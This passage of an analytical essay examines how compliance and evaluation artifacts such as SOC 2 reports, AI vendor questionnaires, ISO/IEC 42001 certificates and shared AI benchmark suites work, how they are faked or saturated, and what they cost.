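Even honest templates can lose information about whatever makes a company unusual, though fabricated results lose all the information. DeepDelver says Lovable's description mentioned security measures, including a virtual private network, that Prescient had not tested. Duos Edge, part of a publicly traded company, replaced the standard description with a detailed one of its own, but its report kept the same tests as everyone else's, so many of the measures it described went untested. The report also claimed to cover all five of the AICPA's categories, although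 the tests covered only security.

Fabrication also reduces the value of honest reports. Suppose honest audits pass 95% of adequate vendors and 25% of inadequate ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.8. If 10% of adequate vendors and 40% of inadequate ones then move to a firm that passes everyone, 95.5% of all adequate vendors and 55% of all inadequate ones will have a clean report, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. If 80% of vendors are adequate, a clean report raises a buyer's confidence that a vendor is adequate to about 94% before the move, but only 87% after it. Buyers can avoid this loss by paying attention to which firm signed the report, but those who only check that a report exists won't.

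### The accountants' response

The AICPA's magazine raised the problem before DeepDelver's investigation appeared, in an article published on 1 February 2026 entitled "Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility". In April it published another on the ethical risks of working with software providers. In May the AICPA told its peer reviewers, accountants who periodically inspect other accounting firms' work, what to look for.

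Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says reviewers should now ask how a firm uses outside software, whether its timelines are reasonable and whether it adapts each audit to the client. AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also lists the hours spent on SOC 2 work as a risk factor. If something looks wrong, the reviewer should select several audits, often about five, from different partners at the firm and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures can lead the reviewer to classify the work as "nonconforming", meaning that it fell short of professional standards in at least one material respect. The firm may then have to change its quality system or pay an outsider to review its completed audits.

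This addresses the weakness the leak exposed, since a copied report can look sound until someone compares it with another. The guidance also focuses on the parts that require an accountant's judgement, which should spare firms whose reports share only standard wording.

Five reports are plenty to detect a firm that copies everything. If half of a large firm's reports come from one template, five chosen at random will include at least two copies about 81% of the time. If only a fifth do, the chance falls to 26%. Firms could also vary the text. Language models made tailored job proposals almost free on Freelancer.com, and they could reword invented test results just as cheaply. A reviewer would then have to check the evidence from the client's systems, or repeat some of the tests, to find out whether the accountant had done any work.

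From 1 June, the AICPA planned to contact the leaders of upcoming peer reviews at accounting firms with SOC 2 clients. Since the mid-2010s, it has also had experts recheck some of the peer reviewers' conclusions. But peer review applies to accounting firms, so it can't be used to discipline a software company that gives those firms false evidence.

### Demand after the exposure

Customers kept asking for SOC 2 reports. In June 2026 Scytale, a compliance software company, hired billboards and a truck with an LED screen during New York's Tech Week. The message was that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 and the start-up didn't have it (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*). An advertisement is weak evidence of what customers want, but Scytale evidently expected start-ups to recognise the situation less than three months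 after the allegations became public. The AICPA was also still describing SOC 2 as a growing business that spring. The clients that left Delve for rival platforms still wanted SOC 2 reports.

There is much less evidence that buyers paid for more checking. Delve offered to pay for repeat audits and penetration tests, its former clients went to the trouble of moving elsewhere, and the AICPA put more work into peer review. Buyers could benefit somewhat from all this without spending anything. The customers who asked DeepDelver's company for its penetration test checked more than most, but they did so before the allegations appeared.

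SOC 2 fits the cost hypothesis better than any of the older schemes except company audits. It has lasted well over five years without a general mandate, it saves vendors and customers much repeated work, and demand grew as software made the reports cheaper. The number of companies selling online software also grew over that period, so the lower price may explain only part of the increase in demand.

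Filing a report unread saves time and also protects the purchasing officer from blame, so either motive could explain much of the same behaviour. Continued demand after the scandal does not settle which matters more, because Delve claimed 1,700 clients, a small part of the market, and a buyer could sensibly conclude that most other SOC 2 reports were still sound. Buyers who cared about the information would probably start favouring particular audit firms and asking for more of the underlying evidence, while buyers who wanted only a file entry would accept the next clean report from any firm.

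## AI vendor questionnaires

A SOC 2 report usually contains little about the data behind an AI model or the mistakes the model makes. Buyers who want to know about those have to ask, and many send the vendor a questionnaire. Sending it takes a few minutes, but answering it can take days.

### From dispatch to decision

A bank that wants an AI assistant to draft replies to its customers might follow the *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) from FS-ISAC, a group through which financial firms share information about cyber threats. Employees of Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Mastercard and other firms helped write the guide.

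A risk manager at the bank begins by rating the purchase from 1 to 3 in five areas, including the intended use, the confidential data involved and the bank's ability to keep operating if the tool fails. The highest rating determines the questionnaire's length. The vendor of an internal research tool might get only the basic questions. The assistant writes text for customers, so its vendor gets the full set, including questions about data retention, activity logs and how the vendor manages product changes. The manager can also question the colleagues who asked for the tool.

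One person at the vendor can rarely answer every question. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations*, written for companies that sell to American colleges, warns that a form may have to pass between several people who know about security, infrastructure, privacy and accessibility.

When the answers come back, the bank's spreadsheet copies them into a final report, which the manager saves as a record of what the bank checked and when. The spreadsheet doesn't calculate a risk rating, so the bank has to do that by its own methods and then approve the purchase, refuse it or ask for changes. FS-ISAC recommends repeating the assessment periodically.

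All this comes on top of the bank's ordinary vendor review. According to *Building AI for the Financial Sector*, which the European banking association AFME wrote with several global banks, banks in the EU and UK have to assess generative AI even when it is a small part of a product. One minor AI feature can therefore delay a large software update. AFME asks vendors to release AI features separately and to let customers turn them off. It also asks them not to exaggerate their use of AI, because a bank has to assess any product whose vendor claims that it uses AI.

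Vendors and customers may not need a questionnaire if the customer can turn the AI features off. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), which it sends to its own suppliers, applies only to products whose generative AI features the customer can't disable. This saves both sides work, but somebody may later turn the features on without asking the questions. EdTech Magazine (2026) describes a university that tries to prevent this by keeping some features off until staff have completed a second review.

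### The shared forms

A vendor benefits from a shared form only if many customers send the same questions. The best-known commercial form is the SIG, short for Standardized Information Gathering. A corporate licence costs $7,000 a year, according to Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire*, and the questions cover 21 subjects, including AI. ComplyDog, a compliance software company, says the full library has 1,855 questions. Each buyer chooses which to send, so two vendors who have both completed a SIG may have answered quite different questions. ServiceNow, whose software can import the SIG, warns buyers that the templates don't include correct answers.

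The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, publishes a questionnaire specifically for AI, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). It links each question to a security or governance measure and leaves room for evidence. Vendors can publish their answers in the Alliance's public STAR registry. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels of listing. Level 1 is a self-assessment, and Level 2 requires an independent assessment.

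American colleges and their vendors can use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT) for free. Volunteers maintain it with EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. Version 4.1.6 has 321 questions, according to *What Is the HECVAT?* by SaltyCloud, a company that sells assessment software. SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* says that 32 of the questions in HECVAT 4 concern AI and that vendors see them only if their product uses AI. UMass asks its vendors to keep a completed copy ready because this speeds up contracts.

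| Form | Main users | Size | AI content | Who judges the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | Buyers in many industries | Selection from 1,855 questions | One of 21 subjects | The buyer, who must decide which answers are correct |
| AI-CAIQ | AI vendors and their customers | Yes/no questions with room for evidence | The whole form | The customer, or the Alliance's automated scoring |
| HECVAT 4 | American colleges | 321 questions | 32 questions, if the product uses AI | The college, starting from a built-in score |
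| FS-ISAC workbook | Financial institutions | Three lengths, depending on risk | The whole form | The bank, using its own rating method |

### The price of a false answer

The Alliance gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as a sample question from the AI-CAIQ. A vendor that has never reviewed its policies can answer yes in a second. If the customer asks for evidence, the vendor can put a new date on an old document.

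The main deterrent to lying is the penalty if the lie is discovered. Suppose a false "yes" wins a contract with a profit of $50,000, and the customer has a 2% chance of discovering the lie. The penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million to make lying unprofitable. Spence's condition fails here because a careless vendor can answer "yes" as easily as a careful one.

A vendor may be tempted to answer some questions with a false "no". SaltyCloud quotes one from an earlier version of HECVAT: "Will institution data be shared with or hosted by any third parties?" An AI vendor that sends students' data to another company's model and answers "no" would have to hide that company from the college. This is riskier than inventing a policy review, because an outage or a breach at the supplier could reveal the arrangement. The college may then have a claim for damages if the contract makes the answers binding,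 but if they are only in a purchasing file, the vendor may lose little more than the customer.

Open questions are harder to answer falsely. TRS, a Texas public pension system, sends AI vendors an *Artificial Intelligence Assessment Form* that begins with "What is your AI's core technology, architecture, and algorithm?" A convincing reply once required somebody who understood the product, but a language model can now write one in seconds. Vendors must also describe the controls they offer over "temperature", a setting that affects how varied a model's responses are. A lie here could lose the sale, since a customer with a trial account can look for the control. But the setting matters much less than whether the system makes dangerous mistakes, which a short trial may not reveal.

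GovRAMP, a non-profit that reviews cloud products for state and local governments, advises buyers in *Asking Your Providers About AI* to look for verifiable claims about data use. It also lists documents to request alongside a questionnaire or instead of one. Faking a document takes more effort than falsely ticking a box, although the templates at the centre of the Delve allegations would have reduced that effort considerably.

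### What buyers spend and what they believe

ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026) reports on a Ponemon Institute survey of 1,465 people who assess vendors of all kinds, not only AI companies. One assessment took more than 40 hours of staff time at 63% of their organisations, and more than 160 hours at 28%. On average, the organisations assessed only 36% of their vendors.

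Waiting for replies adds to the burden. For 60% of the organisations, vendors typically took at least four months to reply, and 27% of vendors never replied. Many vendors evidently refuse or evade burdensome forms, as the fifty-hospital argument assumed they could.

Vendors that answer a questionnaire may not have to change much. Only 16% of organisations had vendors complete at least 90% of the fixes before starting work with them, and 18% required none to be finished by then. Among organisations whose vendors completed half or less, 46% said the business needed the vendor immediately. Under these conditions, a questionnaire can remain in use for years even if it changes few purchasing decisions.

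Of the respondents, 51% said their organisations did not measure whether the assessments worked. Large organisations were more confident than small ones (66% rated their assessments effective, compared with 40%), but about nine in ten in each group had suffered a breach or security incident through a vendor in the past year. The large organisations' confidence may still be justified, because they usually have more vendors and might have had even more incidents without the assessments.

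*State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* (RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, 2020) surveyed 154 professionals about their vendor checks and found that 84% used questionnaires. At 81% of programmes, at least three quarters of vendors claimed perfect compliance. Yet only 14% of respondents were highly confident that vendors met the requirements, and 34% believed the answers. The report also uses the 81% figure for programmes that rarely require vendors to fix anything, so one of the two descriptions may be a mistake.

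If the first description is right, the forms did little to distinguish adequate vendors from inadequate ones unless most vendors were adequate. Suppose half were adequate and all of those passed. With an overall pass rate of 75%, half of the inadequate vendors must also have passed, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. With a pass rate of 90%, the ratio falls to 1.25. Respondents were also just as suspicious however many questions the forms contained.

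Both sponsors benefit from negative findings about questionnaires, since RiskRecon sells security ratings and ProcessUnity sells software for running assessments. RiskRecon also recruited many of its respondents at workshops where its own experts spoke, and about two thirds of the sample worked in finance. The two surveys can't be used to measure a trend. In 2020, 9% of respondents reported a recent vendor-related breach and another 30% declined to answer. In 2026, 90% reported one. A difference that large probably comes from differences in the wording and the samples.

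Interviews with vendors support the survey findings. For *No Silver Bullet*, Asadi, Biering and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people at 15 small and medium-sized Danish software companies. Large customers sent these companies forms with 75 to 300 questions, often similar but not identical, and the companies found the work repetitive. When one company asked its customers to explain questions it didn't understand, several times the customer admitted that "we don't even know what we're asking". The interviewee suspected that some standard obliged these customers to ask.

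The questionnaires had some benefits. One company thought its detailed answers had made it look better than its competitors. A supplier can also use a questionnaire to find weaknesses in its own security, whether or not the customer reads the answers.

### Why buyers alter the standard form

In the 2020 survey, only 16.5% of programmes used an industry-standard questionnaire such as the SIG without changing it. About 42% modified one, and another 42% said they had built their own, though RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute suspect many of this last group were using old templates whose origins nobody remembered.

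Whether the standard forms pass the survival test therefore depends on whether we count modified versions. Fewer than a quarter of programmes use the forms unaltered, but 58% use them in either original or modified form. The SIG itself has lasted, with editions going back to 2008.

The altered forms are a problem for the cost hypothesis. Most buyers chose something other than the available standard form, even though it would have saved vendors work. This counts against the view that savings for both sides are enough for an artifact to survive. Custom forms also survived alongside the standard one despite being harder for vendors to answer, which counts against the view that such savings are necessary. One explanation, from the earlier pricing example, is that a buyer that pays only a fiftieth of the cost of its questions has little reason to cut them.

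Some buyers have good reasons to ask for more. The founders of SecureOS, writing for ISACA, an association for auditors and security professionals, argue that standard questionnaires cover a vendor's general security but miss the risk that comes from how a particular customer uses the product. For example, marketing software is much riskier when it holds personal data than when it holds anonymous data. SecureOS sells an alternative to these questionnaires, but its argument matches Barzel's point that buyers keep checking whatever sellers didn't sort by.

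Other additions reflect what each buyer cares about, so no vendor can prepare for all of them in advance. The ACLU form grew from eight pages in June 2025 to nine in October, by which time it covered environmental impact as well as security, privacy and bias.

In 2020, 62% of respondents named regulation as the main driver of their vendor-risk programme, 22% named executives' orders and 16% named customers' demands. This supports the mandate explanation and means that the cost hypothesis does not cover part of the market. But respondents were describing their whole programme rather than the questionnaire. AFME cites the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act as a reason that banks must check their vendors, and a bank could meet such a duty with various combinations of forms, reports and tests. Even where the law can explain why a bank checks its vendors, cost or habit explains why it uses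 a spreadsheet to do so. Financial firms also made up a large share of the sample, so regulation may be less important elsewhere than it was for these respondents.

### The HECVAT index

For several years, colleges could look up vendors' completed HECVAT forms in a shared index instead of contacting each vendor, and a vendor could fill out one form for every college. This saved both sides work, but the index closed on 31 July 2025 because many of the forms had become outdated, according to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education*. The questionnaire itself remained in use.

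Vendors are supposed to update their answers at least once a year. That may be too slow for AI products, since a tool with no AI features in January could be sending student essays to a language model by June. HECVAT 4, released in early 2025, also added questions on privacy and AI that older forms did not cover.

The index's closure is evidence against the sufficiency version of the cost hypothesis. Reading an old form still took less work than requesting a new one, but that saving mattered little once the answers were wrong. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the index was cheap only because nobody was paying to maintain it. That reply is reasonable only if the hypothesis counted maintenance as a cost from the start.

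The closure of the index also suggests that someone cared about the documents' contents, since an old document would have been enough for colleges that only wanted one to file. However, EDUCAUSE made the decision, so the closure is stronger evidence about the people who ran the index than about the colleges that used it.

The form could survive without the index because vendors keep their own copies and send them on request. They have much more reason to update a copy that might win a sale than one on somebody else's website. This arrangement saves the vendor nearly as much work as the index did, but each college has to email the vendor for a copy.

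EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4 Vendor Assessments at Scale* (2026) describes a plan to share vendor assessments among more than 1,200 Texas school districts through a centre at the University of Texas. This would save districts the work of evaluating vendors' answers as well as collecting them, but the assessments can go out of date, as can entries in the STAR registry. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025) records an insurance software company's answers to version 1.0.2 of the AI questionnaire in November 2025, and the Alliance released version 1.1 in June 2026.

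### Answers written by AI

Vendors can now automate much of the writing. In *RAG for Effective Supply Chain Security Questionnaire Automation*, Reza, Syed and colleagues (2024) describe a system they built that searches a company's security documents for passages related to each question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer.

In a test on material from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the system scored 0.69 for how closely its answers matched reference answers in meaning, compared with 0.64 for a simpler version. Another language model graded the answers on qualities including relevance and faithfulness to the source documents. No human experts checked them. The models are now old, so today's systems should write considerably better answers.

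The main weakness, which better writing won't fix, is that an answer can match the company's policy and still be false because the company doesn't follow it, as one of Delve's clients found. A system would need access to evidence such as backup logs to catch the error, and the vendor would have to want it caught.

### Grades given by AI

Buyers can also automate their review of vendors' answers. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) wrote 18 questions and a set of mostly positive answers from an imaginary technology company. They asked 50 technology and security professionals and five language models to rate the risk in each answer from 0 to 10.

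The models' risk ratings averaged 1.94 and the people's averaged 3.60. Senior staff and specialists averaged higher, at 3.87. The models' and people's ratings had a correlation of 0.81, and both were highest for an answer in which the company admitted it had listed only 85% of its software and updated the list by hand. But when the company said it had listed about 98% of its hardware, people gave an average rating of 3.7, while the models gave ratings between 0.6 and 1.8.

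The experiment by Pinto and colleagues establishes that the models, all from 2025, were less suspicious of favourable answers than professionals were. A buyer who knew this could lower the pass mark to compensate. The experiment can't establish their conclusion that the models underestimate risk, because the company was imaginary and so had no true level of risk, and the professionals disagreed widely among themselves.

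A harder problem is that everyone rated the same company. The correlation measures whether models and people agree about which answers are worrying, but not whether the models can identify worrying vendors, which is what a buyer needs to know. Testing this would involve giving the models forms from many real vendors and comparing the grades with later breaches or the results of thorough inspections. Without other evidence, no grader can distinguish a dishonest vendor from an honest one that gave the same answers.

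The Cloud Security Alliance already sells automated grading under the name Valid-AI-ted. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* describes the original version, for cloud services. A language model scores each section of a vendor's self-assessment and identifies gaps, and vendors that reach the required score earn a badge. Members can submit for free as often as they like, while others pay $595 and can resubmit up to ten times. The Alliance now offers the same kind of badge for AI self-assessments and says the badge doesn't involve a third-party audit.

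Neither the Alliance's description nor THE Journal's gives accuracy figures. Even an accurate grader could lose most of its value if vendors can try repeatedly. Suppose an adequate vendor has a 60% chance of passing each attempt and an inadequate one has a 20% chance, so that a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. If vendors can make up to eleven independent attempts, practically every adequate vendor will eventually pass, but so will 91% of inadequate ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.09.

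Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since an unchanged form should get roughly the same score each time. But vendors receive feedback, which could make later attempts more successful whether a vendor fixes a real gap in its security or only changes the wording. Publishing the number of attempts beside each badge would help buyers a little.

A more modest use of AI is to direct reviewers' attention. EDUCAUSE Review's *Coming in January* (2024) mentions an internal test in which AI compared one vendor's HECVAT forms from different years so that reviewers could look at what had changed. The software doesn't have to decide whether the vendor is safe. The reliability of such tools was still in dispute when EDUCAUSE's *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026) announced a training session on where they help and where reviewers should be cautious.

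### Fewer hours or more questions

Faster answers could save vendors time or lead buyers to send longer forms. At ten minutes a question, a vendor would need 53.5 hours to answer all 321 questions in HECVAT. If AI cut the time per question to two minutes, the work would take 10.7 hours. But buyers could then ask five times as many questions without taking more of the vendor's time than before. The buyer's reading time also used to limit the length of a form, and automated grading removes that limit.

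There is no clear sign yet that assessments take fewer hours. ProcessUnity found that 44% of organisations used AI in their assessments, and the most commonly reported benefit was freeing staff for more valuable work. It didn't compare hours before and after organisations began using AI. In the 2020 survey, the median programme assessed 50 vendors a year for each full-time employee. At 1,800 working hours a year, that allows at most 36 hours per vendor. In the 2026 survey, most assessments took more than 40 hours, which doesn't suggest that the work has become quicker, although the samples are too different for a proper comparison.

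Several vendor reviews now include more questions. HECVAT gained a section on AI, banks added a separate AI assessment to their existing reviews, and the ACLU's form became a page longer in four months. The obvious cause is buyers' concern about a new technology. They might have added the same questions even if vendors still had to type every answer by hand, so this growth is weak evidence that forms get longer when they become easier to answer.

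AI could also make the forms more alike. *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2026) presents a method that groups questions by the security measure they concern, so that assessors can find and reuse existing questions from large collections. A vendor could use similar software to match a customer's unusually worded question to an answer the vendor has already checked. That would reduce the cost of custom forms while letting buyers keep them, which would weaken the case for a standard form.

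### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Most of the Danish companies' complaints would disappear if customers accepted a certificate instead of a questionnaire. For AI, the leading candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had posted their certificates in the STAR registry by October 2025.

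The Alliance describes the certificate as evidence that a management system exists. A company with one has assigned responsibility for AI and has procedures for dealing with risks. The hospital buying chest software could reasonably skip some questions about governance, but it would still have to ask how many tumours the software misses. The certificate can also outlast the product a customer assessed. Asadi and colleagues note that ISO certificates are valid for three years before a renewal audit, and an AI vendor may replace its model several times in that period.

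The Alliance requires both the certificate and a scored self-assessment for a Level 2 listing by this route, so it doesn't treat the certificate as a replacement for questions. Shared Assessments has also added references to ISO/IEC 42001 to the SIG, according to its *Coming Soon*. A buyer could use these references to delete questions that a certificate already covers, or to think of new ones.

Established reports can replace forms. EDUCAUSE tells vendors that most colleges will accept a recent SOC 2 Type II report as a thorough outside review, and that many will consider the Alliance's general cloud questionnaire. One Danish interviewee described customers who stopped asking for reassurance when they saw the name of a large audit firm: "If PwC says it's OK, it's OK." This saves everybody time, but it makes the buyer's decision depend on the quality of the audit.

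The price of certification deters some vendors. One of the Danish companies had followed ISO 27001, the older security standard, without paying for certification, and it found that customers were satisfied with the supporting documents. It avoided certification partly because of the cost and partly because it worried that customers would think its security had got worse if it ever gave up the certificate. A certified company has the same worry at each renewal, and may keep paying after the certificate has stopped saving it any work.

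## Shared evaluation suites for AI models

To learn how many tumours a tool misses, a hospital needs somebody to run it on test cases and count the mistakes, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't provide that number. Evaluation suites let many assessors share the testing work.

A suite includes tests, scoring rules, code that gives the tests to a model and records the replies, and usually a public table of results. Suppose ten assessors want to compare the same twenty models, and writing a test takes 400 hours. Working separately, they spend 4,000 hours writing tests and make 200 test runs. With a shared suite, one group spends 400 hours and makes twenty runs, and everyone else reads the table. Developers also save work because they can publish one score instead of helping with ten trials.

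### Who maintains the suites and who pays

Inspect is free software for building and running tests of language models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, released it in 2024. AISI's chair said in the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* that successful collaboration on testing needed a shared approach. The licence lets anyone copy, change or sell the software, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*.

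A test in AISI's *Inspect* has three main parts. A dataset holds the test scenarios, often with correct answers. A "solver" gives the model each scenario, sometimes over several turns or with tools such as a web browser. A "scorer" then compares the reply with the correct answer or has another model grade it. Outside programmers can add their own methods, according to the *Inspect* documentation.

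The companion library, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 evaluations. AISI reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave up its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect. Apollo cited "features which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure spaces for running AI agents. Other governments have also adopted Inspect. AISI has a reason to advertise satisfied users, but Apollo had already paid for the software it abandoned, so its decision is good evidence of a saving. British taxpayers fund AISI's share of the work, so the saving to users is larger than the overall saving.

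AILuminate is a ready-made safety test. MLCommons, a consortium funded by its members, develops it with the AI Verify Foundation. Its prompts are meant to draw harmful replies from a model in 12 categories, such as bad medical or legal advice. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, there are more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. Several specially trained AI models judge the replies.

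The official test is cheap to run. If replies average 500 tokens (the word fragments developers charge for) and a million tokens cost $10, generating 12,000 replies costs $60, excluding grading. Grading them by hand at two minutes each would take one person 400 hours.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites AILuminate's results, so people outside the consortium use them. In version 1.0, MLCommons graded each model by comparing how often it broke the guidelines with how often several small open models did. If those reference models stay the same, models will crowd into the top grades as they improve, but if MLCommons replaces them, "Good" won't mean the same thing from one year to another.

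Many other scores are scattered across papers, blog posts and company announcements. In February 2026 a research group called the EvalEval Coalition launched Every Eval Ever, a standard file format for results and a shared collection of them. The coalition's *Introducing Evaluation Cards* lists the group's hosts as the University of Edinburgh, the non-profit EleutherAI and Hugging Face, a company whose website distributes AI models. Both developers and outside testers can contribute results. The coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to make a score appear on the model's Hugging Face page. Filing a result takes a little staff time but doesn't require running the model again.

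The coalition also built a tool that summarises the collected results for readers. The paper on the tool, *Evaluation Cards*, counts 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (test suites). These figures don't show how many buyers consult the results. According to the EvalEval Coalition's live *Evaluation Cards* site, 78% of results omit at least one detail of the test setup, most often the length of output allowed. Nobody can repeat such a test exactly, so an assessor who doubts the score has to test the model again from scratch. Canada's government has published principles for evaluators in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, partly to make results easier to compare.

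### How well a question separates two models

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, measures how much each question on a test contributes. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

*P*(*θ*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering correctly. The slope *a* sets how quickly that chance rises as ability increases. For example, two questions might both have a difficulty of 0.5 but have slopes of 2 and 0.4.

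| Model's ability | Chance of a correct answer, slope 2 | Chance of a correct answer, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 99.91% | 80.2% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 85.8% |

The steep question is much better for distinguishing models with abilities 0 and 1. Their chances of answering correctly differ by 46 percentage points on the steep question and by 10 on the shallow one. For models with abilities 4 and 5, the difference on the steep question is only 0.08 points. On 1,000 such questions, the weaker model would miss about one and the stronger would probably miss none. The shallow question is more useful for this pair because the difference on it is nearly 6 points. A new steep question with a difficulty of 4.5 would restore the 46-point difference, which is why people who want to rank the best models keep writing harder tests.

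A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer rank them reliably. This can happen even if every answer is scored correctly. Suppose two models take a 500-question test and get 10 and 5 answers wrong, for scores of 98% and 99%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so the 1-point gap could easily be luck. Mistakes in the answer key make ranking even harder. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is always right will score 98%, and a score of 99% suggests that a model has learned some of the errors.

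### Saturation in eight months

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, went from nearly impossible for AI models to nearly solved in 2026. Models play simple turn-based games without instructions, so they have to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. When the test came out in March, leading models scored under 1%.

The foundation's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that agents do best when they remember what they have done. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by retaining the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long histories. With these settings, the model solved all six levels of one game. No leading model on the official table had got past the first level of that game.

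ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for both arrangements in September, calling the second a "provider adapter". The December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

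Claude leads Gemini by 31 points when both use the standard setup, but a reader who saw only Gemini's 97.5% and Claude's 81.2% would probably pick Gemini. The setup also determines whether the test is saturated. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini by 20.5 points on the standard setup but by only 2.5 points with the adapter, where there is hardly any room left to improve.

Both numbers are correct. A company that plans to use OpenAI's model with its memory features turned on will care more about the adapter score. Somebody comparing models from different developers needs the standard score, or adapters that give every model the same kind of help. A score can mislead when it is reported without its setup. EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted the 99.9%.

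Tests of this kind are also expensive. Running GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort cost $26,098 on the standard setup and $17,332 with the adapter. Medium effort on the standard setup cost more, at $48,090, because the model took more moves to finish the games. GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $4 a task on another set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). At the prices assumed above, an AILuminate reply costs half a cent.

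### Saturation across sixty benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 may be unusual, since developers competed over it publicly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and judged 29 highly saturated. Among those less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The difference was not statistically significant, but 43% is high enough to worry anyone planning to rely on a benchmark for five years.

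Akhtar and colleagues defined a benchmark's saturation index as e^(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. The index is close to 1 when the top five models are too similar to tell apart. The researchers counted 0.7 or more as highly saturated.

The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated uncertainty. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 10,000-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 94%. Treating the benchmark as having 100 questions gives an uncertainty of 3.2 points and an index of 0.91, which counts as very high saturation. Using all 10,000 questions gives an uncertainty of 0.32 points and an index of almost zero. When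 Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, and the study is more reliable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are. The index can also be high when the top models all have similar low scores, in which case a better model could make the benchmark useful again.

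Larger benchmarks were less saturated. This is partly due to how the index is calculated, since more questions mean less uncertainty, but larger benchmarks are also better for detecting small differences. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Answer format made no clear difference.

Keeping the questions private didn't seem to help either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed an effect. Privacy is meant to keep models from learning the answers, and it probably wouldn't stop them from getting better at the task.

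### Leaked questions and selected scores

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include published test questions. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's questions without having seen them. If a fifth of the questions were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right, it will score 67%. The extra 7 points are enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores, even though those scores are far below the maximum. In item response theory, a question's slope measures how well it separates weak models from strong ones, and a memorised question loses its slope because both get it right.

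SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which models fix bugs in real software, illustrates the problem. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the software projects during training. Many of the tasks that models often failed also had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The remaining differences between models' scores were therefore poor evidence of programming ability.

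AILuminate's private prompts protect against this, since MLCommons can publish a grade without publishing the questions. But when a model runs on its developer's own servers, the tester has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them. Test-makers can replace some questions regularly or generate new ones from templates, but this costs money for as long as the suite is in use. If a good question costs $100 to write and check, replacing a quarter of a 1,000-question test each year costs $25,000. The HECVAT index of vendor questionnaires closed because its contents went out of date, and a suite with no budget for new questions could close for the same reason.

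Replacing questions also makes scores from different years harder to compare. A model's score might rise from 70% to 75% because the new questions are easier. Exam boards deal with this by repeating some old questions of known difficulty and using them to place the new ones on the same scale, though the repeated questions are then the most likely to leak.

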